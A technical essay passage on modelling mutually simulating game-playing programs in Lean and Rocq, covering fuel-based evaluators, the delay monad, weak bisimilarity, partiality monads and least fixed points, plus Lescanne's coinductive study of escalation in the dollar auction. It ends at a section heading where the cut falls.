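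Fuel makes the definition acceptable to Lean and does not represent a time limit in their theory. Some of their agents search for proofs up to a maximum length, called the proof budget, and the evaluator checks only whether such a proof exists. Carrying out the search would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs do without running them. The final outcomes do not depend on the amount of fuel, but they can depend on the proof budget, which is part of the agents themselves.

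### Returning a default move

Someone running a tournament may need a move from every program by a deadline. The evaluator can then return a default move, here called `d`, when the fuel runs out:

```
def evalD (d : Move) : Nat → Prog → Prog → Move
  | 0,     _,        _ => d
  | _ + 1, always m, _ => m
  | n + 1, mirror,   q => evalD d n q mirror
  | n + 1, contrary, q => opposite (evalD d n q contrary)
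```

The result is now always C or D, so every game has a row in the payoff table. But a program that receives a move from a nested run has no way to check whether the opponent's code returned it or the fuel ran out.

The Coq textbook begins with an evaluator like this. Another edition of the chapter, Software Foundations' *Evaluation Function for Imp*, compares fuel to gas in a tank. When the fuel runs out, the evaluator stops and returns an empty memory as the final state. The chapter mentions that it could instead return the state the program had reached, so even this simple evaluator has more than one possible default. The chapter then replaces it with an evaluator that can return `None`, because users could not tell a finished program from an interrupted one.

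The table below shows the outcomes of six games when the default is C. Each column is an amount of fuel, and the first letter is the move of the program named first.

| Game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorBot – DefectBot | CC | CD | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| ContraryBot – DefectBot | CC | DD | CD | CD | CD | CD |
| EBot – EBot | CC | DD | DD | DD | CC | CC |
| MirrorBot – MirrorBot | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC |
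| ContraryBot – ContraryBot | CC | DD | CC | DD | CC | DD |
| MirrorBot – ContraryBot | CC | CD | DD | DC | CC | CD |

With no fuel, every program plays the default, even DefectBot. The first three games halt, and their outcomes become correct once there is enough fuel. The same is true of all matches that halt, because whenever `eval` returns a move, `evalD` returns the same one.

Before that point, the outcomes can be wrong. EBot defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot. When EBot has one unit of fuel, the simulation it uses to check this has none and returns the default, C, so EBot defects whatever its opponent would actually do. Although C means cooperate, this default makes two EBots defect against each other until they have four units of fuel.

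Two MirrorBots always play the default, since each copies a move that came from the end of the chain. If we change the default from C to D, they always defect, and each earns 0 instead of 2. With either default, adding fuel doesn't change the result, even though the match would never halt without a fuel limit. A stable answer from `evalD` is therefore not evidence that a match halts.

When ContraryBot plays itself, the result never settles as fuel increases. Each extra unit of fuel adds one reversal, so both copies play the default move when the amount is even and the opposite move when it is odd.

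MirrorBot's and ContraryBot's moves against each other repeat every four units of fuel. Let *m*ₙ and *c*ₙ be their respective moves with *n* units. MirrorBot copies the move ContraryBot makes with one unit less, so *m*ₙ₊₁ = *c*ₙ. ContraryBot reverses the move MirrorBot makes with one unit less, so *c*ₙ₊₁ = opposite(*m*ₙ). Therefore *m*ₙ₊₂ = opposite(*m*ₙ), so MirrorBot's move reverses when the fuel increases by two units and returns to its original value when it increases by four. The same is true of ContraryBot.

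All four cells of the payoff table appear in this cycle. With 1,000 units of fuel, both programs earn 2. With 1,001, ContraryBot wins 3 to −1. With 1,002, both earn 0. With 1,003, MirrorBot wins 3 to −1. If the default is D, the cycle is the same but starts at DD. The organiser could therefore choose the winner by choosing the amount of fuel.

So far, all programs have shared one default, supplied by the evaluator. Suppose instead that each program has its own, and that one MirrorBot has default C and another has default D. With no fuel, they play C and D. With one unit, each copies the move the other made with none, so they play D and C. Each further unit swaps their moves again. One always earns 3 and the other −1, and which one earns 3 depends only on whether the amount of fuel is odd or even.

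Agents that search for proofs face a similar problem when their search fails. Critch and colleagues describe an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a proof budget of 10 characters, the agent cooperates by default with DefectBot, because any proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Critch and colleagues note that a bounded agent that reaches no conclusion still has to act, even if its action is to delay. Returning a default move is therefore a reasonable way to model agents with deadlines, as long as the situation being modelled really includes that default and deadline.

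### What one unit of fuel pays for

Both evaluators use one unit of fuel for each level of nesting, so fuel limits how deep the simulations go, not how much work they do. EBot gives each of its simulations one unit less than it has itself. If every program started three simulations, 10 units of fuel would allow up to 29,524 matches, not counting those with no fuel left. The Coq textbook warns that the number in its own evaluator does not count steps either, because the evaluator passes the same number to both halves of a two-part program.

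There are other reasonable ways to count fuel. The simulations could share one supply, so that the second has only what the first leaves. *Lean4Lean* uses fuel only for calls that nothing else guarantees will end. According to *A Generalized Modality for Recursion* (2018), most fuel-based evaluators use one unit each time they unfold a recursive definition, but the paper's own evaluator lets the amount rise as well as fall. This would normally put termination at risk, but a type system guarantees that every accepted program halts.

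With `eval`, the choice usually affects only how much fuel a match needs. A match that ends does a finite amount of work, so some amount of fuel is enough to finish it under any of these rules. Monotonicity still holds as long as giving a run more fuel never leaves its nested runs with less.

With `evalD`, the choice can change the outcome. Suppose we split ContraryBot into two procedures, so that each simulation now uses two units of fuel. With zero to three units, two copies of the new program play CC, CC, DD, DD, whereas two copies of the old one play CC, DD, CC, DD. The outcomes differ at one and two units, even though the two programs behave identically when fuel is unlimited.

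The two sides of a game also need to start with the same amount of fuel. If one copy of ContraryBot has four units and the other has five, the first plays C and the second plays D, so they earn −1 and 3 even though their source code is identical. This could easily happen if fuel represented seconds and the programs ran on different computers.

### Programs that read the gauge

None of the programs so far can check how much fuel remains. Suppose we add an instruction that lets them do so, and that the organiser starts every match with `N` units, where `N` is at least 2. GaugeBot plays D if it has exactly `N` units and C otherwise. In `eval`, its line would be:

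```
  | n + 1, gauge, _ => some (if n + 1 = N then D else C)
```

When GaugeBot plays against MirrorBot with `N = 10`, the two matches are:

```
eval 10 gauge mirror = some D

eval 10 mirror gauge
  = eval 9 gauge mirror
  = some C
```

GaugeBot earns 3 and MirrorBot earns −1. MirrorBot runs GaugeBot with one unit less fuel than GaugeBot has in its own match, so GaugeBot can tell the simulation from the real match. This couldn't happen without a readable gauge, because in any game that halts, MirrorBot would copy the result of the same match that its opponent plays, and both would make the same move.

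GaugeBot needs the exact value of `N`. If the organiser adds one unit of fuel without announcing it, GaugeBot has 11 units and plays C. MirrorBot runs GaugeBot with 10 units, gets D, and plays D too. MirrorBot then scores 3 and GaugeBot scores −1.

GaugeBot also breaks monotonicity, because it plays C with 9 units of fuel, D with 10 and C again with 11. The earlier definition counts a move as played if some amount of fuel returns it, so GaugeBot plays both C and D. If we instead consider only sufficiently large amounts of fuel, GaugeBot and MirrorBot both cooperate. This is true of the evaluator but not of the tournament, where `N` is 10 and GaugeBot wins.

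MirrorBot would be safe if it could run its opponent with the full `N` units. But then two MirrorBots would keep refilling each other's fuel and never stop, so Lean would reject the evaluator. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that testing a program on sample inputs deters defection only if the program can't distinguish those inputs from the ones it will face in the actual game.

Programs can also get information about fuel without a gauge. CautiousBot, for example, runs its opponent against CautiousBot and copies the move, but defects if the simulation returns `none`. Against CooperateBot, it defects with one unit of fuel, because that leaves no fuel for the simulation. With two or more units it cooperates, so more fuel again changes the answer. Against MirrorBot, it defects with any positive amount of fuel, although the match would never end without a limit.

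Lean rejected agents like CautiousBot when we defined the evaluator with `partial_fixpoint`. It accepts them here because the recursion on `n` ends whatever the agents do with `none`, so whoever writes the evaluator has to leave out of the language the instructions that make such agents possible. The monotonicity proof is a useful check, since it fails if CautiousBot or GaugeBot is included.

Even if the language has no instruction for reading fuel, the system that runs the program may reveal it. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes an example in CompCert-SSA, a version of a C compiler whose correctness its developers proved in Coq. The Coq code treats the compiler's fuel as an unknown natural number. The executable OCaml version defines fuel as one more than itself, so it never runs out. Code translated from Coq normally cannot distinguish this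 from a very large number.

Circular fuel, a number that stays the same when one unit is removed, can make a program contradict a theorem proved about it in Coq if Coq programs are allowed to test whether two numbers are stored at the same place in memory. A program can then remove one unit of fuel and compare what is left with the original. For a real natural number, the two are different, so one can prove in Coq that the program never returns "true". With circular fuel, they are the same object, so the program does return "true". Our evaluator would also violate its theorems. We can prove that `eval` returns `none` for two MirrorBots, but with fuel that never runs out, the executable program would never return anything.

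## Coinductive types: an endless run as a value

An organiser who uses fuel has to decide in advance how deep a simulation may go. Coinductive types remove that decision because the evaluator returns the run itself as data, one step at a time, and the data may go on for ever. Two MirrorBots simulating each other produce a run that never contains a move, but we can still define that run and prove things about it.

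### Data with no last piece

Unlike an element of an inductive type, an element of a coinductive type may contain infinitely many constructors, provided that a program can always compute the next one in finitely many steps. This property is called productivity, and for infinite data it takes the place of termination. Capretta used a coinductive type to represent computations that may never finish. In lightly simplified Rocq, it is:

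```
CoInductive Delay (A : Type) : Type :=
  | now   : A -> Delay A
  | later : Delay A -> Delay A.
```

`now a` is a computation that has returned the value `a`. `later x` takes one step and then continues as `x`. Most authors call this type the delay monad. A monad has an operation that chains computations. Here, it runs one computation until it returns a value, then starts another that may depend on that value.

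If we declared the same two constructors as an inductive type, every element would be a finite number of `later`s followed by a value. The coinductive declaration also allows a chain with no value at the end:

```
CoFixpoint never : Delay Move := later never.
```

This definition refers to itself without making anything smaller, so it would fail the termination check. It passes the productivity check because it supplies a `later` before it refers to itself. The definition `x := x` fails both because it neither makes anything smaller nor supplies a constructor. Type checking also stays finite, because Rocq unfolds `never` only when a case analysis depends on whether the next constructor is `now` or `later`, and then only by one step.

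The type `Delay Empty` also contains an endless chain, but this does not prove a false statement. To get an element of `Empty` from the chain, we would need a function from `Delay A` to `A` for any type `A`, which Rocq would reject because it might run forever.

### Matches as chains of steps

An evaluator for the constant programs and MirrorBot is now easy to write:

```
CoFixpoint play (p q : Prog) : Delay Move :=
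  match p with
  | always m => now m
  | mirror   => later (play q mirror)
  end.
```

Each nested run adds one `later`. Here are MirrorBot's matches against CooperateBot and against itself:

```
play mirror (always C)
  = later (play (always C) mirror)
  = later (now C)

play mirror mirror
  = later (play mirror mirror)
  = later (later (play mirror mirror))
  = ...
```

Rocq accepts the evaluator because its only recursive call is directly inside `later`. A match between two MirrorBots evaluates to the endless chain `never`. This chain is available to the compiled program, unlike the `none` of `partial_fixpoint`, which exists only in the logic. The program can produce as much of the chain as the organiser requests, and the organiser can stop at any point.

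ContraryBot has to reverse a move that may arrive after many steps. We can write a function `map` that passes every `later` through unchanged and applies `opposite` to the move at the end, if there is one. ContraryBot's line would then be:

```
  | contrary => later (map opposite (play q contrary))
```

Rocq rejects this line because its syntactic check allows only constructors around a recursive call, and `map` is an ordinary function. The definition is nevertheless productive, because `map` returns one constructor for each constructor it reads.

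Other functions in the same position can make the computation get stuck. Suppose `skip` removes the first `later` from a chain, and consider `bad := later (skip bad)`. The first constructor of `bad` is `later`. The second is the first constructor of `skip bad`, which `skip` finds by looking up the second constructor of `bad`, so the computation never gets past this point. The definition of `bad` has the same form as ContraryBot's line, so a check that looks only at the position of the recursive call cannot distinguish them.

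### Two ways to admit ContraryBot

One solution is to carry a flag that records whether to reverse the final move, as `run'` did in Lean.

```
CoFixpoint playF (flip : bool) (p q : Prog) : Delay Move :=
  match p with
  | always m => now (if flip then opposite m else m)
  | mirror   => later (playF flip q mirror)
  | contrary => later (playF (negb flip) q contrary)
  end.
```

The function `negb` swaps true and false. A match starts with `flip` set to false, so from here on `play p q` means `playF false p q`. Every recursive call is directly inside `later`, and Rocq accepts the definition.

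In Lean, the flag left ContraryBot's move against itself unspecified. With the delay monad, the result of that match is `never`, because the flag alternates forever but the run never reaches a `now` where the flag would matter. This creates no contradiction. Reversing the move at the end of an endless chain changes nothing, so `never` satisfies ContraryBot's equation.

The evaluator follows a general rule that Capretta uses to define functions. For each state, the programmer gives either a final value or another state to try next. Capretta outlines a proof that a small language with this rule can express every computable function. In our evaluator, the state consists of the flag and the two programs. A flag is enough for ContraryBot because reversing a move twice restores it. EBot must keep track of which simulation it is running and what to do with the answer, so its state needs a list of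 unfinished tasks. Capretta handles ordinary recursive functions similarly, by carrying a function to apply to the eventual result.

The other solution is to give the checker more information about `map`. *Normalization by Evaluation in the Delay Monad* (Abel and Chapman, 2014) uses sized types in Agda, which it describes as a new and experimental feature. The type of each delayed computation includes a size, which is a lower bound on how many times we can safely ask for its next piece. A definition is productive if it calls itself only at smaller sizes. The type of `map` guarantees that we can safely ask for at least as many pieces of its output as of its input, so Agda can accept ContraryBot's original line. `skip` cannot have such a type because it loses a step.

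Abel and Chapman's chaining operation also preserves size, so they can use it directly inside recursive definitions. Danielsson had written a similar evaluator in an earlier version of Agda, but needed a workaround to satisfy its syntactic check. Abel and Chapman first write their evaluator as a productive function, then prove separately that every run ends. The same order suits a tournament, where the organiser can define all matches at once and then ask which halt. A guarded variant of the delay type, which belongs with step-indexing, also accepts ContraryBot.

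### When two runs count as equal

A delayed computation `x` converges to `a`, written `x ↓ a`, if it returns `a` after finitely many steps. Two rules define this relation inductively. `now a` converges to `a`, and `later x` converges to `a` if `x` does.

Divergence has a single coinductive rule: `later x` diverges if `x` does. To prove that `never` diverges, we apply this rule to the proof we are constructing. Capretta admits that this looks circular. It is valid because each use of the rule accounts for one more `later`, just as the definition of `never` supplies one `later` at a time.

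Capretta proves that a computation diverges if it converges to no value. If `x` converges to no value, it cannot be `now a`, so it must be `later y`. Then `y` cannot converge either, because `x` would converge too. The same argument applies to `y`, and so on. But we cannot prove in Rocq that every computation either converges or diverges, for the same reason that Leroy needed extra axioms. Abel and Chapman point out that inspecting an `Option Move` once shows whether there is a move, whereas inspecting a delayed move may show only another delay.

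MirrorBot against CooperateBot gives `later (now C)`, and CooperateBot against MirrorBot gives `now C`. We often want to treat these as the same result. Ordinary equality is too strict for this, as Knapp notes, because it also compares the number of steps. Capretta defines a looser relation, weak bisimilarity, with two rules:

- `x` and `y` are weakly bisimilar if both converge to the same value.
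- `later x` and `later y` are weakly bisimilar if `x` and `y` are. A proof may use this rule infinitely many times.

Under the first rule, finite differences in speed do not matter, and the second makes any two endless computations equal. Capretta proves that the resulting relation is an equivalence and never holds between a halting computation and an endless one.

Convergence has to be inductive so that a proof can skip only finitely many steps. If we replaced the first rule with "`later x` is weakly bisimilar to `y` if `x` is", and let proofs use that infinitely often as well, `never` would be weakly bisimilar to `now C`, since we could remove one `later` after another without ever having to compare a value. The same argument would make `never` weakly bisimilar to `now D`.

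All three endless matches among our programs give the same chain of `later`s, so we cannot tell from the delay monad how many solutions their equations have.

Weakly bisimilar computations are still different elements of `Delay Move`. *Multi-clocked Guarded Recursion Beyond ω* (2025) notes that researchers often keep them separate and track the relation explicitly, but that they can also be merged to produce a partiality monad.

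### The same moves as with fuel

The delay monad agrees with the fuel evaluator `eval` about every match that halts. To prove it, we need a function that looks through a limited number of constructors:

```
look 0       x         = none
look (n + 1) (now a)   = some a
look (n + 1) (later x) = look n x
```

First, `look n (play p q)` equals `eval n p q` for every `n`. The proof is by induction on `n`, for all pairs of programs and both settings of the flag. If the flag is true, the claim is that `look` returns the reverse of what `eval` returns. With `n` equal to 0, both sides are `none`. With `n + 1`, there are three cases:

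- If `p` is a constant program, both sides return its move, reversed if the flag is true.
- If `p` is MirrorBot, `look` removes one `later`, `eval` uses one unit of fuel, and both go on to the match of `q` against MirrorBot with `n`. The two sides agree by assumption.
- If `p` is ContraryBot, the same happens, except that `eval` reverses the result and `playF` changes the flag, which has the same effect.

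Second, `x ↓ a` holds exactly when `look n x` is `some a` for some `n`. Given a derivation of `x ↓ a`, we set `n` to the number of rule applications in it. Conversely, if `look n x` is `some a`, it reaches `now a` after removing fewer than `n` `later`s, each of which gives one use of the second convergence rule.

Together, these facts show that `play p q` converges to `a` exactly when some amount of fuel makes `eval` return `a`. The smallest sufficient amount is one more than the number of `later`s. They also show that a match diverges exactly when `eval` returns `none` for every amount of fuel. Monotonicity needs no separate proof, because looking further along a fixed chain cannot change its earlier steps.

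The number of `later`s no longer matches the fuel needed when agents run several simulations in turn. Fuel measures depth, so EBot needs only four units against itself, but in the delay monad the steps of successive simulations add up. If each simulation adds one `later`, the match between two EBots has eleven before it returns C. The theorem still holds, by induction on the fuel in one direction and on the number of `later`s in the other. The second induction works because each simulation has fewer `later`s than the whole run, and monotonicity again lets us give all the simulations the same amount of fuel.

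### Agents with a stopwatch

An agent that receives its opponent's run as a chain of steps can count them. Abel and Chapman note that the delay monad makes the speed of convergence observable, and compare it to an earlier model by Escardó in which functions can measure how quickly their arguments terminate. The following function gives up after `k` steps and returns D:

```
limit k       (now a)   = now a
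limit 0       (later x) = now D
limit (k + 1) (later x) = later (limit k x)
```

HastyBot runs its opponent against HastyBot, copies the opponent's move if it arrives within three steps, and otherwise defects. Its line in the evaluator would be `later (limit 3 (play q hasty))`. Like `map`, `limit` returns one constructor for each constructor it reads, so the definition is productive, though a Rocq version would again have to keep the limits in the state.

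HastyBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and both earn 2. It defects against a slower CooperateBot that takes five steps before it plays C, so HastyBot earns 3 and the slow program earns −1. HastyBot treats the two versions of CooperateBot differently even though they make the same move against everyone and their runs are weakly bisimilar.

Two HastyBots defect against each other. If `x` is the run of either one, then `x = later (limit 3 x)`. If `x` returned a move within three steps, `limit` would pass it on unchanged, and `x` would take one step more than itself, which is impossible. So the limit must run out, and both programs play D after four steps. HastyBot and MirrorBot also both defect. Without the limit, HastyBot would be identical to MirrorBot and neither match would end, so the time limit alone causes the mutual defection.

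Unlike CautiousBot, HastyBot has its limit in its own source code, so its move is always the same within one evaluator. But the move depends on where the evaluator's author puts the `later`s. If the author counted every instruction instead of every nested run, an opponent that was within the limit might exceed it.

Whether to allow `limit` depends on the situation being modelled. Programs on real computers can usually read a clock, and the delay monad describes them well. Modelling agents that respond only to moves requires either leaving `limit` out of their language or proving that each agent gives weakly bisimilar results when its opponents' runs are weakly bisimilar. Agents built from `map` and chaining meet this condition.

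### Infinite auctions and the rationality of escalation

Coinductive types can also represent games that have no last round, such as the dollar auction, which Martin Shubik introduced in 1971. Two bidders take turns to add a dollar to their bids or stop. When one stops, the other gets an object worth *v* dollars, and both pay what they have bid. In experiments, people often bid far more than the object is worth. Shubik and several later authors regarded this escalation as paradoxical or irrational. The computer scientist Pierre Lescanne used coinductive types in Coq to question this standard judgement.

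Lescanne (2011) writes in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* that they reached this view by cutting the auction off at some point, finding that the bidders should stop at once, and extending the result to the auction without a limit. He argues that properties of finite games need not carry over to infinite ones. His formalization defines a game coinductively as either an end point with payoffs or a player's turn followed by two further games. A strategy profile adds the player's choice at each turn. It is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, at every turn, the player's choice does at least as well as the alternative, given the profile's later choices.

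If both bidders stop at every turn, their strategies are not an equilibrium when *v* > 1. If Alice has bid *n* dollars and stops, her payoff is −*n*. If she bids once more and Bob then stops, her payoff is *v* − (*n* + 1), which is higher by *v* − 1. Lescanne proves that there is an equilibrium when Alice always stops and Bob always continues, and another when their roles are reversed. The proof assumes that the strategies are an equilibrium from the next round onward and checks the current round, which is valid for the same reason as the proof that `never` diverges.

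Lescanne had first believed the opposite, and writes that he changed his mind only when he failed to prove it in Coq. But *Deconstruction of Infinite Extensive Games using Coinduction* (Lescanne, 2009) had reported a Coq proof that stopping at every turn is an equilibrium. The payoffs in that paper probably explain the difference. They give Alice the same amount whether she stops or bids once more and Bob then stops, so she gains nothing by winning the object. Coq cannot check whether a game's payoffs describe the intended auction.

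In both of the 2011 equilibria, the auction ends immediately or after one bid, and the case for escalation combines the two. At each turn, Alice can continue because this is her first move in the equilibrium where Bob always stops, and Bob can continue because of the equilibrium where Alice always stops. If both reason this way every time, the auction never ends. Lescanne's *Dependent Types for Extensive Games* (2018) proves in Coq that there is a strategy profile in which every choice along the way is rational in this sense, but which never reaches an end point.

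With the 2011 payoffs, stopping at every turn is not an equilibrium even with a cap on the number of bids. Whoever may place the last bid will place it if *v* > 1, so the other bidder should stop beforehand. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so one bidder always continues and the other always stops. Which bidder continues depends on whether the cap is odd or even, so each cap selects one of Lescanne's two equilibria. Without a cap, both remain, which makes escalation possible.

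The result needs several further conditions:

- The bidders must believe that their money is unlimited. Lescanne accepts that escalation is irrational if resources are finite, and that bidders who notice the danger may revise their belief.
- An equilibrium must lead to an end point from every position, including positions that the players never reach. Otherwise some payoffs would be undefined. Endless bidding fails this condition, so it is not itself an equilibrium.
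- When testing for a Nash equilibrium, a player may change only finitely many choices. Lescanne argues that a person with finite capacities could not consider infinitely many changes.
- A rational player needs only to make a move that belongs to some equilibrium, and may rely on a different equilibrium from the one the opponent is following.

The last condition is the most doubtful, because Alice must still expect Bob to stop at every future turn even after he has continued fifty times. Lescanne (2013), in *A simple case of rationality of escalation*, concedes that ignoring past moves in this way may not be realistic and offers a simpler game in which they reveal less. Whoever stops gets 0 and the other player gets 1. In one family of equilibria, Alice always continues and Bob stops at infinitely many of his turns, though he may continue any number of times before the first stop. In the other,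 the roles are reversed. Alice therefore cannot tell which kind of equilibrium Bob has in mind, however long he has continued.

Cutting this game off gives contradictory results, much as ContraryBot's default move did. If the cut comes after Alice's turn, she should always continue and Bob may do anything. If it comes after Bob's turn, the players' roles are swapped.

The 2018 paper describes a version in which the players have no preference between the outcomes. They too can rationally go on for ever, but only in a weak sense of "rational". Removing the last round does not always add equilibria. In the centipede game, players could earn more by continuing, but under backward induction they stop at once. For an infinite version, *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* still identifies only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which both players stop at every turn.

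An infinite game also differs from an endless computation. The dollar auction contains infinitely many possible turns, but if Alice always stops, it ends at her first turn. We can follow the choices in a profile and record the result in the delay monad, with a `later` for each turn and a `now` for the payoffs at the end. Some profiles then converge and others diverge. Two MirrorBots produce only one chain, which neither program can leave because their programmers made all the choices before the match began. Their steps are also free, whereas each bid in the auction costs a dollar. Lescanne's argument that continuing can be rational at each turn does not apply to them, because they have no turn at which they could stop.

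## Partiality monads: undefined outcomes and least fixed points

The delay monad lets HastyBot distinguish a fast CooperateBot from a slow one. A partiality monad treats runs as equal if they differ only in the number of steps. Its type of outcomes, `Move⊥`, contains C, D and an undefined value ⊥ (bottom), which stands for every run that never returns.

`Option Move`, with `none` as ⊥, can model non-termination only if we assume classical principles, as Veltri (2017) notes in *A Type-Theoretical Study of Nontermination*. A program can always check whether an element of this type is `none`, so an evaluator that returned the right element for every match would solve the halting problem. In the constructive versions of `Move⊥`, as in the delay monad, we cannot prove that every element is C, D or ⊥, only that no element differs from all three.

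### Making slow and fast runs equal

One option is to keep the delay monad and pair it with weak bisimilarity. A type paired with an equivalence relation is a setoid, and Capretta proved that the delay monad is still a monad in this setting. However, every function on runs then needs a proof that it respects the relation, even if the function never inspects `now` or `later`. *Partiality, Revisited* (Altenkirch, Danielsson and Kraus, 2017) mentions "setoid hell" as an informal name for the work of writing these proofs.

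A quotient type changes equality by grouping weakly bisimilar runs into classes, which are its elements. To define a function on the quotient, we define it on runs and prove that weakly bisimilar runs give equal results. Users of the function then cannot see the individual runs.

Chaining computations is difficult in the quotient. Suppose `x` may return a value `a`, and we then want to continue with `f a`. In the delay monad, we copy each `later` of `x` and continue with the run `f a` when we reach `now a`. In the quotient, `f a` is a class of runs, so we have to pick one. We cannot wait for `x` to return before picking, because constructive logic does not let us assume that `x` either returns or does not. We therefore have to pick a run for every `n`, to use if `x` returns after `n` steps.

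The axiom of countable choice provides these picks. It states that if each of the types P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on has an element, then some function gives an element of each. *Quotienting the delay monad by weak bisimilarity* (Chapman, Uustalu and Veltri, 2017) uses it to prove that the quotient is a monad. Veltri shows that weaker principles are also enough, but according to *Multi-clocked Guarded Recursion Beyond ω*, the proof still seems to require countable choice.

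Our agents mostly avoid this problem. If `x` returns a move, only two values of `f` matter, `f C` and `f D`. We can pick one run from each of two classes without an axiom, and different picks give weakly bisimilar results. The axiom becomes necessary when simulations return something from an infinite type, such as a number.

### Two definitions without runs

Altenkirch and colleagues avoid the picks by defining a type `A⊥`, together with an order ⊑ on it, without mentioning runs. The type has an element for each `a` in `A`, an element ⊥, and an element ⊔`s` for each increasing sequence `s`. The order is reflexive and transitive, puts ⊥ below everything, and makes ⊔`s` the least upper bound of `s`. Another rule makes `x` and `y` equal if `x` ⊑ `y` and `y` ⊑ `x`. This is a quotient inductive-inductive type. "Inductive-inductive" means that the type and the order refer to each other, and "quotient"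 means that the definition also specifies which elements are equal.

Chaining now works without any choice axiom, but the type theory has to support such definitions. In 2017, Altenkirch and colleagues called this extension experimental and had to postulate the type's rules in Agda. They could still use it to verify a compiler for a small functional language. Chapman and colleagues found that a simpler type, defined without an accompanying order, gives an equivalent monad.

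Every run determines an element of `A⊥`, namely the least upper bound of the sequence that is ⊥ until the run returns and then stays at the returned value. Two runs give the same element exactly if they are weakly bisimilar, so `A⊥` contains a copy of the quotient. Altenkirch and colleagues use countable choice to prove that every element of `A⊥` comes from a run. The hard case is an element ⊔`s`, where we already know that each `s`ₙ comes from some run. We pick a run for each `n`, interleave all of them, and return the first value that appears. Because `s` is increasing, no two of these runs can return different values. *Uniform Elgot Iteration in Foundations* (2021) reports that without countable choice, reasonable partiality monads seem to have strictly more elements than the quotient.

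*Partial Elements and Recursion via Dominances in Univalent Type Theory* (Escardó and Knapp, 2017) takes a third approach. A partial element of `A` consists of a proposition P, which in univalent type theory is a type with at most one proof, and a function from proofs of P to `A`. For a match, P is the statement that the match halts. This resembles the domain predicate `Halts`, but here the outcome includes P, so we can write down the outcome before we know whether P is true. For two MirrorBots, P is false, and the outcome is ⊥. *The Scott model of PCF in univalent type theory* (de Jong, 2019) uses partial elements to model a small programming language with unrestricted recursion, and needs neither choice nor quotient inductive-inductive types.

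The definition allows any proposition as P, including statements that no program could confirm. Knapp's example of a partial function that cannot be computed lists exactly the programs that never halt. One can exclude such functions by requiring P to be a claim that some entry in a given infinite sequence of bits is 1. "The match returns within `n` steps for some `n`" has this form. But this restriction brings back the choice problem, since Knapp proves that chaining these functions requires a weak choice principle that cannot be proved in his type theory. He proposes a restricted class, the disciplined maps, which can be chained without that principle.

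Lean users can mostly ignore these difficulties. Lean's library includes excluded middle and the axiom of choice, so `Option Move` can serve as `Move⊥`, and `partial_fixpoint` uses it this way.

### The order and the least fixed point

In every version, `x` ⊑ `y` means that if `x` has a value, then `y` has the same value. ⊥ is therefore below both moves, and neither move is below the other:

```
   C     D
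    \   /
      ⊥
```

This order compares how much has been determined, so D is above ⊥ even if the players would rather have no outcome than defect. Nothing lies strictly above a move, so if C ⊑ `y`, then `y` = C. Both limits on agents will depend on this property in some form.

A function `f` is monotone if `x` ⊑ `y` implies `f(x)` ⊑ `f(y)`. It is continuous if it also maps the least upper bound of every increasing sequence to the least upper bound of the sequence's images. Informally, a continuous function that returns a move has used only a finite stage of its input.

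Every continuous function has a least fixed point, which is the limit of the sequence

⊥, *f*(⊥), *f*(*f*(⊥)), …

The sequence is increasing because ⊥ ⊑ *f*(⊥), and monotonicity lets us apply *f* to both sides as often as we like. Let *u* be its least upper bound. By continuity, *f*(*u*) is the least upper bound of *f*(⊥), *f*(*f*(⊥)) and so on. This is the same sequence without its first term, ⊥, so it has the same least upper bound, and *f*(*u*) = *u*. If *v* is another fixed point, then ⊥ ⊑ *v*, so *f*(⊥) ⊑ *f*(*v*) = *v*, and likewise for every later term. Since *v* is an upper bound of the sequence, *u* ⊑ *v*. Altenkirch and colleagues point out that we can write down the least upper bound for any monotone function, but need continuity to prove that it is a fixed point.

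To evaluate agents, we apply this to a table `r` that lists the outcome of every match. The following function produces a new table from an old one:

```
step r (always m) q = m
step r mirror     q = r q mirror
step r contrary   q = opposite (r q contrary)
```

Here `opposite` leaves ⊥ unchanged. We compare tables entry by entry, and `step` is continuous because each new entry depends on at most one old entry. If we start with a table in which every outcome is ⊥ and apply `step` `n` times, the entry for `p` against `q` is `eval n p q`, with ⊥ in place of `none`. These tables are successive approximations to the least fixed point, so its entry for `p` against `q` is a move exactly when `eval n p q` returns that move for some `n`.

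### MirrorBot and ContraryBot

For the endless games, we can solve the equations directly. In the last row, *x* is MirrorBot's move and *y* is ContraryBot's.

| Game | Equations | Solutions in `Move⊥` | Least solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorBot – MirrorBot | *x* = *x* | every element | ⊥ |
| ContraryBot – ContraryBot | *x* = opposite(*x*) | only ⊥ | ⊥ |
| MirrorBot – ContraryBot | *x* = *y*, *y* = opposite(*x*) | only *x* = *y* = ⊥ | *x* = *y* = ⊥ |

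The iteration never leaves its starting point in any of these games, because copying or reversing ⊥ gives ⊥.

When ⊥ is allowed as an outcome, games between these programs always have a solution, and exactly one is least. This answers LaVictoire and colleagues' objection to self-consistent outcomes. However, neither an outcome of ⊥ nor an endless chain in the delay monad shows how many solutions the equations had in `Move`.

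The least solution provably exists and agrees with running the programs, but using it as the outcome is a choice. We could instead choose the solution C for two MirrorBots. Mutual cooperation satisfies their equation, but running them would never return C.

### No agent can set a timeout

HastyBot used the function `limit k`, which returns the opponent's move if it arrives within `k` steps and D otherwise. Whatever the value of `k`, no function `T` on the quotient does the same.

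To prove this, we compare `now C` with the run that takes `k + 1` steps and then returns C. These two runs are weakly bisimilar, so they are the same element of the quotient and `T` must give the same result for both. But `limit k` returns C for `now C` and D for the slower run. `T` would have to return both C and D for one input, which is impossible because C and D are different.

The same argument rules out other functions that depend on speed. Capretta defines a race, which runs two computations side by side and returns the result of whichever finishes first. He notes that it does not respect weak bisimilarity, since racing `now C` against `later (now D)` returns C, but adding two steps to the first computation changes the result to D. A timeout is a race between the opponent's run and a clock that returns D after `k` steps. A race does respect weak bisimilarity if the computations cannot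 return different results. Capretta uses such a race to compute the least fixed point, by racing all the approximations *f*(⊥), *f*(*f*(⊥)) and so on.

The proof is about functions on the quotient and does not show that real programs cannot use clocks. Using the quotient as an agent's input restricts the agents we can model, and we have to keep the delay monad to study HastyBot.

### No agent can respond to an endless run

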